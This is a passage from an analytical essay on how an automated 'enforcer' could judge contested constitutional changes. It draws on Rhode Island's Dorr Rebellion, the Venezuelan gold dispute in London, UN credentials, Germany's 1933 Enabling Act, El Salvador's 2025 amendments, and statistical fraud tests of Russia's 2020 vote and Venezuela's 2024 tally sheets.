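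The charter government treated the vote as void. In April 1842 each side held its own election, which made Dorr governor under the new constitution and Samuel Ward King governor under the charter. Dorr's men tried to seize the Providence arsenal in May, but their cannon misfired, and by the end of June the rebellion had collapsed.

Martin Luther, a Dorr supporter, sued Luther Borden and other militiamen who had broken into his house under martial law. If the people had validly replaced the charter, the militiamen had no lawful orders and were trespassers. Luther offered to prove the vote with witnesses and the ballots, on which the voters had written their names. The Supreme Court held in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) that the trial court was right to refuse this evidence.

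Chief Justice Roger Taney saw that the ballots could not settle the matter, because a court would have to know who was entitled to vote before it could count them, and the charter and Dorr's constitution had different rules on that. He also pointed out that a state judge's office depended on the charter government, so a judge who found that the government had lost its authority would be finding that he was no longer a judge. A ruling for Luther would also have made that government's taxes, salaries and court judgments unlawful after the fact.

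Taney left the choice to Congress and the President. The Constitution obliges the United States to guarantee every state a republican form of government, and he reasoned that Congress decides which government is lawful when it seats a state's senators and representatives. Congress had also authorised the President to send troops when a state's legislature or governor asked for help against an insurrection, so the President had to decide who the governor was. President John Tyler had recognised King and promised to support him, and Taney held that no court could question that decision.

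Tyler had not weighed the ballots either. He backed the government already in office. If Dorr's figures were right, the side with the seals and the arsenal had fewer supporters than its rival. An enforcer loyal to the charter would have rejected every change, because the charter provided no valid way to make one. The charter legislature eventually called its own convention, whose constitution widened the vote and took effect in 1843.

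### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England faced a similar choice over gold it held for Venezuela's central bank. Two boards claimed to run the central bank and sent the Bank of England conflicting instructions. The UK Supreme Court's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021) sets out how this happened. Nicolás Maduro claimed re-election as president in 2018, in a vote that Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly declared that he had usurped the office and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was interim president of Venezuela. The Assembly passed a "Transition Statute" allowing Guaidó to appoint boards to protect state assets abroad, and he appointed one for the central bank. Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared the statute and the appointments void. Guaidó's side replied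 that the tribunal's judges were corrupt and worked for Maduro.

Each side therefore had official documents, and the seals did not establish which side had authority. The Transition Statute bore Guaidó's seal as president, although his own lawyers accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control of the country. The Bank asked the English courts whose instructions to follow on the gold, which was then worth about $1.95 billion.

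In February 2020 a judge wrote to the Foreign Secretary to ask whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and whom it recognised as head of government. The reply quoted a statement of February 2019 that recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President" until credible elections could take place. It did not mention a head of government or expressly deny that Britain still recognised Maduro in some other capacity. Britain had also kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. The Court of Appeal thought that Britain might be treating Guaidó as the rightful president and Maduro as the president in practice, and wanted to put further questions to the Foreign Office.

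In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that the statement was clear enough. Under the "one voice" principle, British courts must accept the government's word on whom it recognises, so Guaidó was president and Maduro was not president "for any purpose". The judges rejected an older view that such a statement is merely the best evidence available. Lord Lloyd-Jones explained that the issue is the government's own attitude, and only the government can say authoritatively what that is. In Searle's terms, the statement is closer to a declaration than an assertion, and a court can rely on it completely because it is not a report of events in Caracas.

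Recognition also limited how far the courts examined procedure. Maduro's board argued that the Transition Statute was not law because nobody had published it in the Official Gazette, as Venezuela's constitution requires. The Supreme Court would not consider the point unless a judgment of the Venezuelan tribunal deserved recognition in Britain. It sent that question back to the Commercial Court, adding that British judges could not follow any ruling that depended on Guaidó not being president. Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor (2023), in *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*, report that the Court of Appeal took the same view in June 2023 and held that the one voice principle ruled out recognising the tribunal's judgments.

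Guaidó's interim government had by then disbanded, on 5 January 2023 according to Conventus Law, and Britain had withdrawn its recognition of him without recognising Maduro. The Court of Appeal left the Commercial Court to decide what should happen next.

The dispute has continued since American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reported that the British foreign secretary told Parliament Britain would still not recognise the new leadership. The United States did recognise it, according to Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026). An enforcer would therefore now obey Rodríguez if it deferred to Washington, but not if it deferred to London.

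In August 2026 the Rodríguez government and representatives of the opposition-led Assembly agreed to recover the gold together and spend it on rebuilding after June's earthquakes. IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026) valued the 31 tonnes at about $4 billion. The agreement has not released the gold. On 8 December MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026) reported the British embassy's position that the Bank cannot act until a UK court issues a new order establishing who has legal authority over it. The freeze has prevented either claimant from taking the gold, but it has also prevented its use for the earthquake victims whom both now say they want to help.

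### Seats at the United Nations

Each year the nine states on the Credentials Committee of the UN General Assembly examine the documents that delegates bring from their governments. The Assembly's rules require a head of state, head of government or foreign minister to sign them. This requirement doesn't help when two people claim to be the foreign minister. Under a 1950 resolution, the Assembly should consider such cases in light of the UN Charter's principles and the circumstances, which gives it a good deal of freedom.

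Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. The country's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the UN General Assembly, and the army dismissed him the next day. The army then nominated a replacement, while a government formed by ousted legislators asked for Kyaw Moe Tun to stay. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 and nominated their own ambassador to replace the fallen republic's. The Assembly's Credentials Committee postponed both decisions that December and again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

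Postponing a decision favours whoever held the seat before the dispute began, even though the committee avoids declaring a winner. Sitting delegates keep their seats until the Assembly decides otherwise. Kyaw Moe Tun has continued to speak for Myanmar, and a diplomat of the former republic for Afghanistan, although neither represents the people who control the capital. The same happened when the Taliban first held Kabul, from 1996 to 2001.

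The committee's members are also governments with their own interests. China, Russia and the United States are customarily members, and in July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government. The committee could therefore change its decision because its members' foreign policies had changed, without any new evidence about what Afghans want.

### Testing the rules on a usurper

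An enforcer could copy five rules from these cases: name one certifier, set a deadline, let a court correct the certificate, defer to an outside recogniser, and freeze the disputed asset until the dispute ends. Suppose the president of the imaginary country loses the vote to lengthen his term from five years to seven. He seizes the capital, the official seals and the officer who certifies amendments, and sends the enforcer a certificate that the amendment passed. Legislators who have escaped abroad tell the enforcer that it failed.

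An enforcer that recognises only one certifier will accept whatever that person certifies. This rule is a good defence against outsiders, such as the unauthorised electors of 2020, but not against whoever controls the certifier's office. A security feature on the certificate doesn't help, because that person can use it too.

A deadline helps only if the right thing happens when it expires. Someone has to become US president on 20 January, so the Electoral Count Reform Act must produce a result even at the risk of a wrong one. An amendment can usually wait, so the enforcer's designers could provide that nothing changes unless a certificate has survived a period of challenge. But the president can prevent any challenge by closing the courts for that period, so it should run only while challengers can be heard. Under that rule, however, he could indefinitely delay a genuine amendment that shortened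 his term by keeping the courts closed.

Courts can correct a false certificate only if the official who issued it cannot control the judges. A governor cannot dismiss federal judges, but a president with soldiers in the capital can probably replace or intimidate the national court. Its rulings would then add no evidence beyond the president's own certificate. Guaidó's side made this complaint about the Venezuelan tribunal. Moving the final decision to judges abroad would solve the problem but give foreigners power over the constitution.

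Deferring to an outside recogniser has the same drawback, and it is a poor substitute for judging the amendment. Foreign governments normally decide whom to deal with, not whether 96 or 104 legislators voted yes. A recognised president could still send a false certificate, and an enforcer that followed the British courts would not examine the procedure behind it. Recognition can also end overnight, as Guaidó's did. It is still useful as a warning, because a usurper who seizes the capital does not thereby control other countries' foreign ministries. If several governments that normally disagree all refuse to deal with the president, the enforcer has good reason to doubt his certificate.

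Freezing works better for gold than for law, because the Bank can leave bars in a vault, but the enforcer must treat the president as either in office or out of it on the day the five-year term ends. In practice, freezing an amendment means applying the old text. That is the right result here, and the president's certificate gains him nothing. However, if any rival message could start a freeze, anyone able to forge one could block a genuine amendment. The one-fifth rule in Congress suggests requiring a substantial number of identifiable legislators to sign the challenge. The enforcer also needs a rule for ending the freeze, or it could last as long as the one in London. Even then, the old text is not always the right default. In Rhode Island, a freeze would have left the charter in force, as Governor King wanted.

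## Legislatures under threat or in one party's hands: Germany 1933 and El Salvador 2025

An enforcer that receives rival certificates can tell that something is wrong, but there was no rival certificate on 23 March 1933, when the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act. The act let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote count was not in doubt, but the deputies voted among armed men. The count was also not in doubt in El Salvador on 31 July 2025, when the Legislative Assembly voted 57 to 3 to end presidential term limits. Those deputies apparently voted as they wished, and the dispute is over whether they had the power to make the change.

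### A vote with every number in order

The Enabling Act had to meet the requirements for a constitutional amendment. Two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members, or 432, had to attend, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. With 538 members voting, the Act needed 359 votes and received 444. All 94 votes against it came from Social Democrats. Clerks recorded the final vote by name, and *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 2010) reproduces the roll call.

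That evening the Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved the Act by 66 votes to none, and President Paul von Hindenburg signed it. According to its preamble, as translated in *The Enabling Act* (German History in Documents and Images), the law "meets the requirements for legislation altering the Constitution". A verifier that read only these records would have accepted the amendment. Even the debate would have looked free, because the Social Democrats' chairman, Otto Wels, spoke against the bill.

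### What the totals left out

After a fire in the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hitler blamed the Communists and persuaded Hindenburg to suspend most civil liberties. All 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were absent on the day of the vote because they were under arrest or on the run. Armed men from the SS and SA, the Nazi party's paramilitaries, stood inside and outside the hall, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers*. Hitler told the deputies to choose "between war or peace", which Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* describes as a veiled threat.

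The Reichstag also changed its rules at the same sitting. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, an index to the official minutes, gives the purpose as preventing obstruction. The Reichstag could now exclude members who took no part in its work, and the index records that anyone it could exclude in this way counted as present. By contrast, the historian Richard Evans, quoted in *Enabling Act of 1933*, says that the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, left the Communists out of the membership when he worked out the quorum, which Evans calls "an illegal act".

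The 538 deputies present met the old quorum, and the Act would have passed with 444 of 645 votes (69%) even if the 107 missing left-wing deputies had all come and voted no. An enforcer that checked separately whether each irregularity had changed the result might therefore have dismissed them all.

With the missing deputies in their seats, the Act would have failed if 15 of the members who voted yes had voted no. With those deputies absent, 86 would have had to switch. The Catholic Centre Party, the largest group whose support was in doubt, cast only 72 votes, too few to defeat the Act. If the Centre and the Social Democrats had both stayed away, only 372 members would have been in the hall, 60 short of the old quorum. The new rule prevented such a boycott from blocking the vote by counting the absent members as present.

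It is hard to say how freely the Centre's deputies voted. Their leader, Ludwig Kaas, had bargained for promises about the Church and Catholic schools, and some deputies may have thought the bargain worthwhile. But Hitler also vouched for the personal safety of waverers, which suggests they were voting under threat.

Police records of the arrests, the exiles' whereabouts, and witnesses who saw the guards would have exposed the coercion. Outside evidence would also have undermined the Reichsrat's unanimous vote. Evans points out that the government had by then overthrown state governments, so the chamber no longer properly represented the states. The minutes show that at the same sitting the Reichstag dealt with a motion to release ten deputies from detention, and the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index lists their names. A verifier that checked the minutes as well as the vote totals would have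 detected that some members could not attend.

### El Salvador's supermajority

El Salvador's 1983 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions that protected the ban. One of them, in the amendment article (Article 248), forbids changes to the rules on presidential alternation.

On 1 May 2021 the Assembly, controlled by allies of President Nayib Bukele, removed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber, the court that decides constitutional cases. It gave them no hearing, and it appointed replacements the same day without following the constitutional selection procedure. Four months later the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again. Bukele did so in February 2024 and won nearly 85% of the valid votes.

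Under the old Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution, one Assembly had to approve an amendment by a simple majority, and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. The outgoing 84-seat Assembly voted on 29 April 2024 to add a faster route. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024) reports 66 votes in favour, with 43 required. The new Assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to 3, with 40 required. Since then, a single Assembly has been able to approve an amendment and then ratify it with the votes of three-quarters of its members (45 of 60). Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, holds 54 seats and its allies three, according to AP's *El Salvador's Congress clears hurdle to speed constitutional reforms* (2025).

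The change met the old rule's numerical requirements but gave voters little say. A two-Assembly rule can let voters elect the second Assembly knowing what it will be asked to ratify, but in this case they had already elected it when the outgoing Assembly approved the change.

The Assembly used the faster route on 31 July 2025 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, and abolish the run-off. It also cut Bukele's current term short so that he could stand in 2027. Olmedo says the whole process took three hours and 47 minutes. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) gives a longer span, from 4:34 to 9:57 p.m.

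The Assembly had to publish the approved text in the official gazette before ratifying it. To prove publication, the party's leader in the chamber, Christian Guevara, held up two numbered certificates and told doubters to check the gazette's website. The latest issue there was a week old, and the new one had not appeared by noon the next day. An enforcer would have had an official certificate of publication but could not have found the published text. The website may have been updated late, or officials may have certified the issue before it was printed.

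The government argues that voters gave the party its majority and the party used it lawfully. The party's deputies argued that joint elections would save money and bring stability. Bukele, quoted in ABC News' *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (2026), said that 90% of developed countries let their head of government stand for re-election indefinitely. But many of those leaders are prime ministers, whom a parliament can dismiss between elections.

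In survey results that Olmedo cites, 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, but 57.9% thought it at least somewhat likely that criticising him or the government would bring them trouble. The government has ruled under emergency powers since 2022 and has imprisoned more than 90,000 people. Many Salvadorans credit these measures with making the country safer. The Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group quoted in 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026), says the government has also used them to silence critics.

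Neither the election result nor the fear settles whether the amendment was valid. The critics' best legal point is that when the Assembly rewrote Article 248, it kept the article's ban on changing the alternation rules, then broke that ban six months later. An enforcer could have found this by reading the constitution, without evidence about what happened in the chamber.

The Assembly has since used the faster route again. On 17 March 2026 it approved life sentences for murderers, rapists and terrorists, in an amendment that 57 deputies sponsored. Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6* (2026) requires the same Assembly to ratify the amendment. On 20 November the electoral tribunal registered Bukele for the February 2027 election, finding that he met the constitutional requirements.

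### When an amendment rule changes itself

The January 2025 change raises a puzzle that the philosopher Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, took from the Danish jurist Alf Ross. Ross treated an amendment as a logical deduction. Applied to El Salvador, it runs as follows:

1. An amendment is valid only if one Assembly approves it and the next ratifies it.
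2. Two successive Assemblies have approved a new Article 248.
3. The new Article 248 is therefore valid, and an amendment can be valid with the approval of only one Assembly.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so the deduction fails. One could reply that the two rules never apply at the same time. Ross answered that the argument needs both, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one. He concluded that an amendment rule cannot validly amend itself.

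Suber accepts that there is a contradiction but denies that it makes the change unlawful. He notes in *Self-Application* that 47 of the 50 American states have changed their own amendment clauses, and that no court has struck down any of the changes. He holds that a new amendment clause is law if the country's people and officials accept it as law.

Afonso da Silva (2004) argues the opposite in *A Fossilised Constitution?*. He says a legislature gets its amending power from whoever made the constitution, so it can't change the limits of that power, just as a president can't extend his own powers. An enforcer that followed this view would reject changes like El Salvador's, but it would also reject the changes in those 47 states, and a country could never lawfully improve a bad amendment rule.

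He also attacks a more permissive theory, the "double amendment", which lets a legislature repeal the clause that protects a rule and then change the rule. El Salvador's reform fails even on that theory, because the Assembly did not first repeal the protecting clause. Germany is a partial parallel. The Enabling Act allowed the cabinet to depart from the constitution but not to affect the Reichstag or Reichsrat as institutions, yet the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934.

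A program can handle Ross's contradiction by testing the new amendment clause against the old one and then overwriting the old one. Wrongly accepting an ordinary amendment makes the enforcer apply one bad rule, but wrongly accepting a new amendment clause is more dangerous. The enforcer will then test every later amendment against the wrong standard and pass those amendments without making any further mistake. A change to the amendment clause can also look harmless. One Nuevas Ideas deputy defended the change to Article 248 as "adding one more lock".

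Suber's test is hard to automate because acceptance emerges only gradually, and the Salvadoran officials whose acceptance would count include judges and legislators from the side that made the change. The enforcer's founding rules could instead delay any new amendment clause until after the next general election. In El Salvador, this would have kept the faster route closed until 2027 and let voters decide who would use it. The delay would also apply to urgent fixes to the clause made in good faith.

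### Signs of coercion and their innocent explanations

An enforcer can detect missing members by comparing the roll call with the list of those elected, but some may be absent in protest. The deputy Josef Felder, whose recollections appear in SPD Stuttgart's *Otto Wels*, said that some Social Democrats in 1933 wanted to send Göring a sharply worded resolution and leave. The roll call would not have distinguished them from colleagues in prison. Police also sometimes arrest a legislator for an ordinary crime, but that can hardly explain a whole party's absence.

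A legislature may change its quorum during an epidemic, or because a small group keeps walking out to block all business. The enforcer should look at when the change happened and whom it helped. A change that applies from the next session deserves less suspicion than one adopted hours before the vote it affects.

A short debate or a lopsided vote is weak evidence that an amendment is illegitimate. Short debates are common when the parties have already agreed or an emergency is pressing. In March 2025, Mexico's lower house approved a ban on consecutive re-election by 477 votes to none (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). A short debate is more worrying when the proposal is contentious and the opposition has had no time to read it, as in El Salvador.

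New judges may have replaced others whose terms had ended, or whom the legislature removed for corruption after a proper hearing. El Salvador's Assembly, however, replaced a whole court in a day. It did so four years before the July 2025 vote, so an enforcer that checked only the weeks before the vote would have missed it.

Press access is weak evidence of whether legislators are voting freely. They sometimes exclude reporters just to discuss military secrets, and they can be under threat even when the session is recorded. BBC World Service's *The Enabling Act* uses recordings made inside the Reichstag on the day of the 1933 vote, when the deputies were in danger despite the microphones.

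Members can give better evidence once they are out of danger. Silence may only mean that a member has nothing to complain about, and a member who complains from abroad may just resent losing, so several accounts that agree would be better than one. Wels went into exile and helped to organise his party there, according to German History in Documents and Images. But the Enabling Act had taken effect long before he could speak from safety. An enforcer would have to wait for such testimony before acting on the amendment, or give members a way to send it privately while they were still in danger.

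## Doubtful national votes: Russia 2020 and Venezuela 2024

In the German and Salvadoran cases, everyone agreed on how many legislators had voted yes. A national vote is harder to verify, because officials count it at tens of thousands of polling stations and an outsider usually sees only their figures. Russia's 2020 constitutional vote is a test of how much fraud an outsider can detect from those figures alone. Venezuela's 2024 presidential election did not amend a constitution, but it left a different kind of evidence. The opposition held printed results from most polling stations, and they contradicted the official total.

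### Russia's vote on 206 amendments

On 1 July 2020 Russia finished voting on 206 constitutional amendments, which voters had to accept or reject as a package. One of them allowed Vladimir Putin to run for two more terms and perhaps stay in office until 2036. *Suspect peaks in Russia's "referendum" results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov, 2020) explains that the vote did not count as a referendum under Russian law, so referendum law did not apply. The authorities wrote special rules instead, ostensibly to limit the spread of Covid-19. Voting lasted a week, and officials set up makeshift polling stations in streets and at companies and public bodies. Riddle's *Where was the people's will in Russia's referendum* reports that, by official figures, almost 60 million people, four-fifths of those who took part, voted before the main day. Observers could not watch most of this early voting.

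The election commission announced that 77.92% had voted yes on a turnout of 67.97%. Only one region, the Nenets district in the Arctic, recorded a majority against, according to The Moscow Times' *Final Vote Result Shows Big Majority for Putin Reforms* (2020). The physicist Sergey Shpilkin, who has studied Russian election data since the 2000s, estimated that 65% had voted in favour on a turnout of about 45%, according to Meduza's *Here's why statisticians are calling Putin's constitutional plebiscite the most fraudulent vote* (2020).

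On that estimate the amendments still won, but with the support of about 30% of the electorate, not the official 53%. The legal significance of the difference depends on the amendment rule. A rule requiring only a majority of those voting would be met either way, but a rule requiring half the electorate to take part would be met only on the official figures.

### Turnout and the winning share

Shpilkin's estimate relies on the fact that stuffing ballot boxes with yes votes raises both turnout and the yes share. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 400 vote, 240 for the amendments and 160 against. Turnout is 40% and the yes share is 60%. Officials then add yes ballots for half of the 600 people who stayed at home. Turnout rises to 70%, and the yes share rises to 77% (540 of 700). On a chart that plots every station's turnout against its yes share, stuffing moves a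 station up and to the right, away from the stations where no ballots were added.

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, drew this chart for twelve elections in eleven countries. In most of them the stations or districts formed a single cloud. In Russia and Uganda the cloud had a long smear towards the corner and a second cluster where nearly everyone had voted and nearly everyone had chosen the winner. To measure the effect, they simulated elections with known amounts of fraud:

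1. Each simulated district gets its real number of voters. The computer draws its turnout and its support for the winner from bell curves fitted to the main cloud.
2. In a chosen fraction of districts, it moves some of the non-voters and some of the opposition's ballots to the winner.
3. In another, usually much smaller fraction, it moves almost all of them.
4. It tries every pair of fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the pair that best reproduces the real distribution of votes.

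For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the best fit had the milder fraud in 64% of districts and the extreme kind in about 3%. For Switzerland, both fractions were zero.

Polling stations in Russia's 2020 vote formed two clusters. One was centred on about 43% turnout and 65% voting yes, and the other began at about 70% turnout and 75% voting yes. The official national result fell between the clusters, where there were few stations.

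Shpilkin treats the lower cluster as honest, and we can roughly reproduce his calculation from the national totals alone. The commission reported 57.7 million yes votes, which implies about 16.35 million other ballots. If the true ratio was 65 to 35 everywhere, 16.35 million opponents would imply 30.4 million supporters. That leaves 27.3 million yes votes unexplained and puts real turnout at 43%. The calculation assumes that officials only added yes ballots. If they also recorded some no votes as yes, there were more real opponents, and the same ratio implies more real supporters and higher turnout.

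Published accounts of Shpilkin's own estimate of suspect votes vary. Meduza reports more than 20 million, The Moscow Times' *Data scientist claims staggering fraud at Russia's constitution vote* (2020) gives up to 22 million, and the Kennan Institute gives over 26 million. Given this spread, the method seems better at detecting irregularities than at measuring their scale.

### Too many round percentages

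A second test checks for signs that officials chose a percentage first and worked out the votes afterwards. Russian polling stations report numbers of ballots, not percentages, so a station with 1,020 ballots whose officials want to show 85.0% in favour must report 1,020 × 0.85 = 867 yes votes. The round percentage appears only when someone divides 867 by 1,020. Round percentages at thousands of stations need an explanation, though a single one could be chance.

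Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, calculated how many polling stations should report a round percentage by chance. They call a percentage round if it is within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number, which is true of a tenth of all values. A station's turnout and its winner's share therefore each have about a 10% chance of being round, and the chance that at least one is round is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

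That figure is approximate, because a small station can produce only certain percentages. They therefore ran a simulation in which each station keeps its real number of registered voters, and each simulated voter turns out with a probability equal to the station's reported turnout. The simulation generates the winner's votes in the same way, counts the round stations across the country, and repeats the process 10,000 times.

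Although the simulations start from the reported figures, random variation keeps them from reproducing most forged round percentages. If 1,020 simulated voters each have an 85% chance of voting yes, the total falls between 856 and 878 about two-thirds of the time and is exactly 867 (85.0%) only about once in 29 runs. A country with many forged 85.0% results would therefore have far more polling stations with round percentages than its simulations would.

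In the Russian elections of 2000 and 2003, the number of polling stations reporting round percentages was within the range expected by chance. In all five national elections from 2004 to 2012, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations, by roughly 1,000 to 2,000 stations. The 2020 vote had the largest excess on record, with 3,670 more than expected among 96,765 stations. Kobak and his co-authors also tested percentages ending in a half, such as 84.5%, which should not attract a forger, and found no excess in the earlier elections. Elections in Germany, Spain and Poland also passed the test.

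Some of the 2020 patterns are visible without statistical analysis. In the town of Klintsy, almost all the odd-numbered stations reported a turnout of 90.0% and almost all the even-numbered ones 91.0%. Stations in Kazan clustered tightly around 65% turnout and 77% yes, which puts the reported yes vote at half of all registered voters.

The number of false votes cannot be calculated from the number of extra stations with round percentages, because a dishonest station may have many genuine ballots, and many dishonest stations probably reported percentages that were not round.

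### Honest anomalies and careful forgers

Regional differences among voters can make a chart look strange without any fraud. Klimek and colleagues found two clusters in Canada because Quebec gave the winning Conservatives far less support than most other provinces did, although turnout was similar. In Finland, a populist party's campaign brought out new voters in most of the country but not around Helsinki, which smeared the cloud of points. Their model still estimated zero fraud in Canada, and they argue that local differences cannot explain thousands of districts with full turnout and unanimous support. Such differences are harder to rule out as a cause of the milder smear.

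Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum shows how convincing a false alarm about fraud can look. Officially, 59% voted to keep President Hugo Chávez (Carriquiry 2012, *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum*). Statisticians reached opposite conclusions from the same data. One argument for fraud was that the correlation between votes against Chávez and earlier petition signatures was 0.98 at stations with voting machines but only 0.6 at stations with paper ballots. It looked as if someone had programmed the machines to compute votes from signatures. But Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, points out that the paper stations were smaller and included embassies, where people had less chance to sign. When she left out the embassies and the larger stations, both correlations were 0.93.

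Round percentages are harder to explain without fraud, since regional culture doesn't make people vote in exact multiples of one per cent. Comparing neighbouring stations also helps. In the city of Nalchik, most stations reported about 90% in favour, but a few, scattered at random, reported about 40%.

The tests do not find signs of fraud in every election held by a government that has critics. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found signs of ballot stuffing that were statistically significant but weaker than Russia's. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) applied the same test to the later vote and found no significant effect.

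Passing these tests proves little, however, because the methods are public and a forger can work around them. He can avoid round percentages by adding a few random votes, and avoid the link with turnout by changing "no" votes to "yes" at the same rate everywhere without adding any ballots. Kronick thinks a government could "without much difficulty" fabricate results that no statistical test would catch. Shpilkin's method can also miss very thorough fraud, because it needs honest stations for comparison. In parts of the Russian Caucasus, almost every station reports near-total turnout and support, so his model treats those results as realistic. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) examined Russian municipal elections in which the statistics largely agreed with recorded evidence of fraud, and concluded that disguised fraud may take several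 tests to find.

None of these tests detects pressure on voters. The Moscow Times reported that the election monitor Golos received more than 2,100 complaints about the 2020 vote, including complaints that employers had forced staff to take part. Suppose that nobody stuffs the box at the station with 1,000 voters, but a factory manager orders 300 workers to go and vote yes. Turnout rises to 70% and the yes share to 77%, exactly as before. The chart is the same as for the stuffed box, even though the count is now accurate and the workers were coerced.

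The Russian authorities have always maintained that their official results are genuine. Putin's press secretary called the 2020 vote a triumphant referendum on trust in Putin. An enforcer with only the published figures would have strong evidence of fraud, but it could not reconstruct the true result without assuming which polling stations reported honest counts.

### Venezuela's printed tally sheets

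On 28 July 2024, President Nicolás Maduro stood for re-election against Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. The opposition had turned to González after the authorities barred the winner of its primary, María Corina Machado. Shortly after midnight, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote to González's 44.2%. Contrary to its normal practice, it published no results for individual polling stations.

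In Venezuela, a voter identifies herself by fingerprint, chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, checks a slip the machine prints showing her choice, and puts it in a box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet, or *acta*, with each candidate's total. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes the tally sheet's security features. Poll workers and party witnesses sign on the touchscreen, and the machine prints their signatures on special paper. The top of the sheet shows a hash computed from the machine's electronic record, which is a 32-character code according to Caracas Chronicles' *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard. Here's Why* (2024). The bottom has a digital signature and a QR code that lets a phone read the results.

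The machine then sends its results to the council, and each party's witness has a legal right to a paper copy. Poll workers also open about half the ballot boxes, chosen on the spot, and count the slips by hand in front of the witnesses. The hand count can expose a machine rigged to give every voter a correct slip but print false totals.

The opposition prepared in case the council published nothing. It trained 90,000 party representatives to get a copy of the sheet before transmission and scan its QR code with a special app, ABC News reported. Volunteers then took the sheets to local offices for scanning. Within days the campaign had put 24,532 sheets online, covering 81.7% of the 30,026 polling stations, and by 7 August the total had reached 25,073, according to ABC 17 News (2024).

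| | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
| **Official result of 2 August** | 5,326,104 (43.2%) | 6,408,844 (52.0%) |
| **Published sheets (81.7% of stations)** | 7,156,462 (67.1%) | 3,241,461 (30.4%) |
| **The same sheets, plus every registered voter at the missing stations for Maduro** | 7,156,462 (50.2%) | 6,818,005 (47.8%) |

The last row is the Carter Center's test of whether the missing sheets could have changed the winner. The stations without a published sheet had 3,576,544 registered voters, but González was 3,915,001 votes ahead in the published sheets, so he would have won even if all those voters had chosen Maduro. The first two rows also show that the official result is false if the sheets are genuine, because González cannot have received more votes at four-fifths of the stations than in the whole country.

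### Are the sheets genuine?

The Carter Center inspected original sheets and found that they had the special paper, signatures, hashes and digital signatures. It also compared a random sample of 100 published images with the opposition's data and found no discrepancies. For MOE Colombia's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), Colombian election observers read 21,952 of the sheets by computer and found that the QR codes agreed with the printed totals. Rumours of repeated signatures prompted a manual check of at least 100 images, which found one case where signatures looked similar.

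These checks would not detect machines rigged in González's favour. According to Kronick, such a fraud would have required the opposition to hack or conspire with the machines' manufacturer, which the government's own council had chosen. Thousands of officials and pro-Maduro witnesses would also have had to keep quiet about hand counts that disagreed with the sheets. The opposition did not collect the hand-count forms systematically, but several dozen witnesses had photographed theirs, and all the legible ones matched the sheets. The hand counts were probably less thorough than the rules required. A journalist who covers Venezuelan elections told Kronick that poll workers had opened about 30% of the boxes, not the required 55%.

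The government says the sheets are forgeries and blames a cyberattack for the missing station results. The Carter Center considers forgery on that scale implausible. It also notes that the council itself said the transmission network was isolated from the internet, and that the council could have given the parties the results on a flash drive. The council cancelled three audits due after the election, including one that would have compared the machines' memories with the paper slips. The Supreme Tribunal reviewed the material at Maduro's request and upheld his victory on 22 August, but it published no method and excluded opposition witnesses. This ruling would add little evidence for an enforcer, because the judges confirmed the council's figures without letting anyone else see them.

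The council's first announcement has an oddity similar to the Russian round percentages. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704, a total of 10,058,774. Multiplying that total by 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% gives those three numbers to the nearest vote. In a real count of that size, only about one vote figure in 10,000 falls on an exact tenth of a per cent, and here all three do. The second announcement doesn't have this pattern. A mathematician at the University of Santiago, interviewed by Usach, published a paper treating the pattern as manipulation. A milder explanation is that someone had only the rounded percentages and the overall total, and calculated the votes from them. Either way, the numbers in the first announcement did not come straight from a tally.

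### Copies in rival hands

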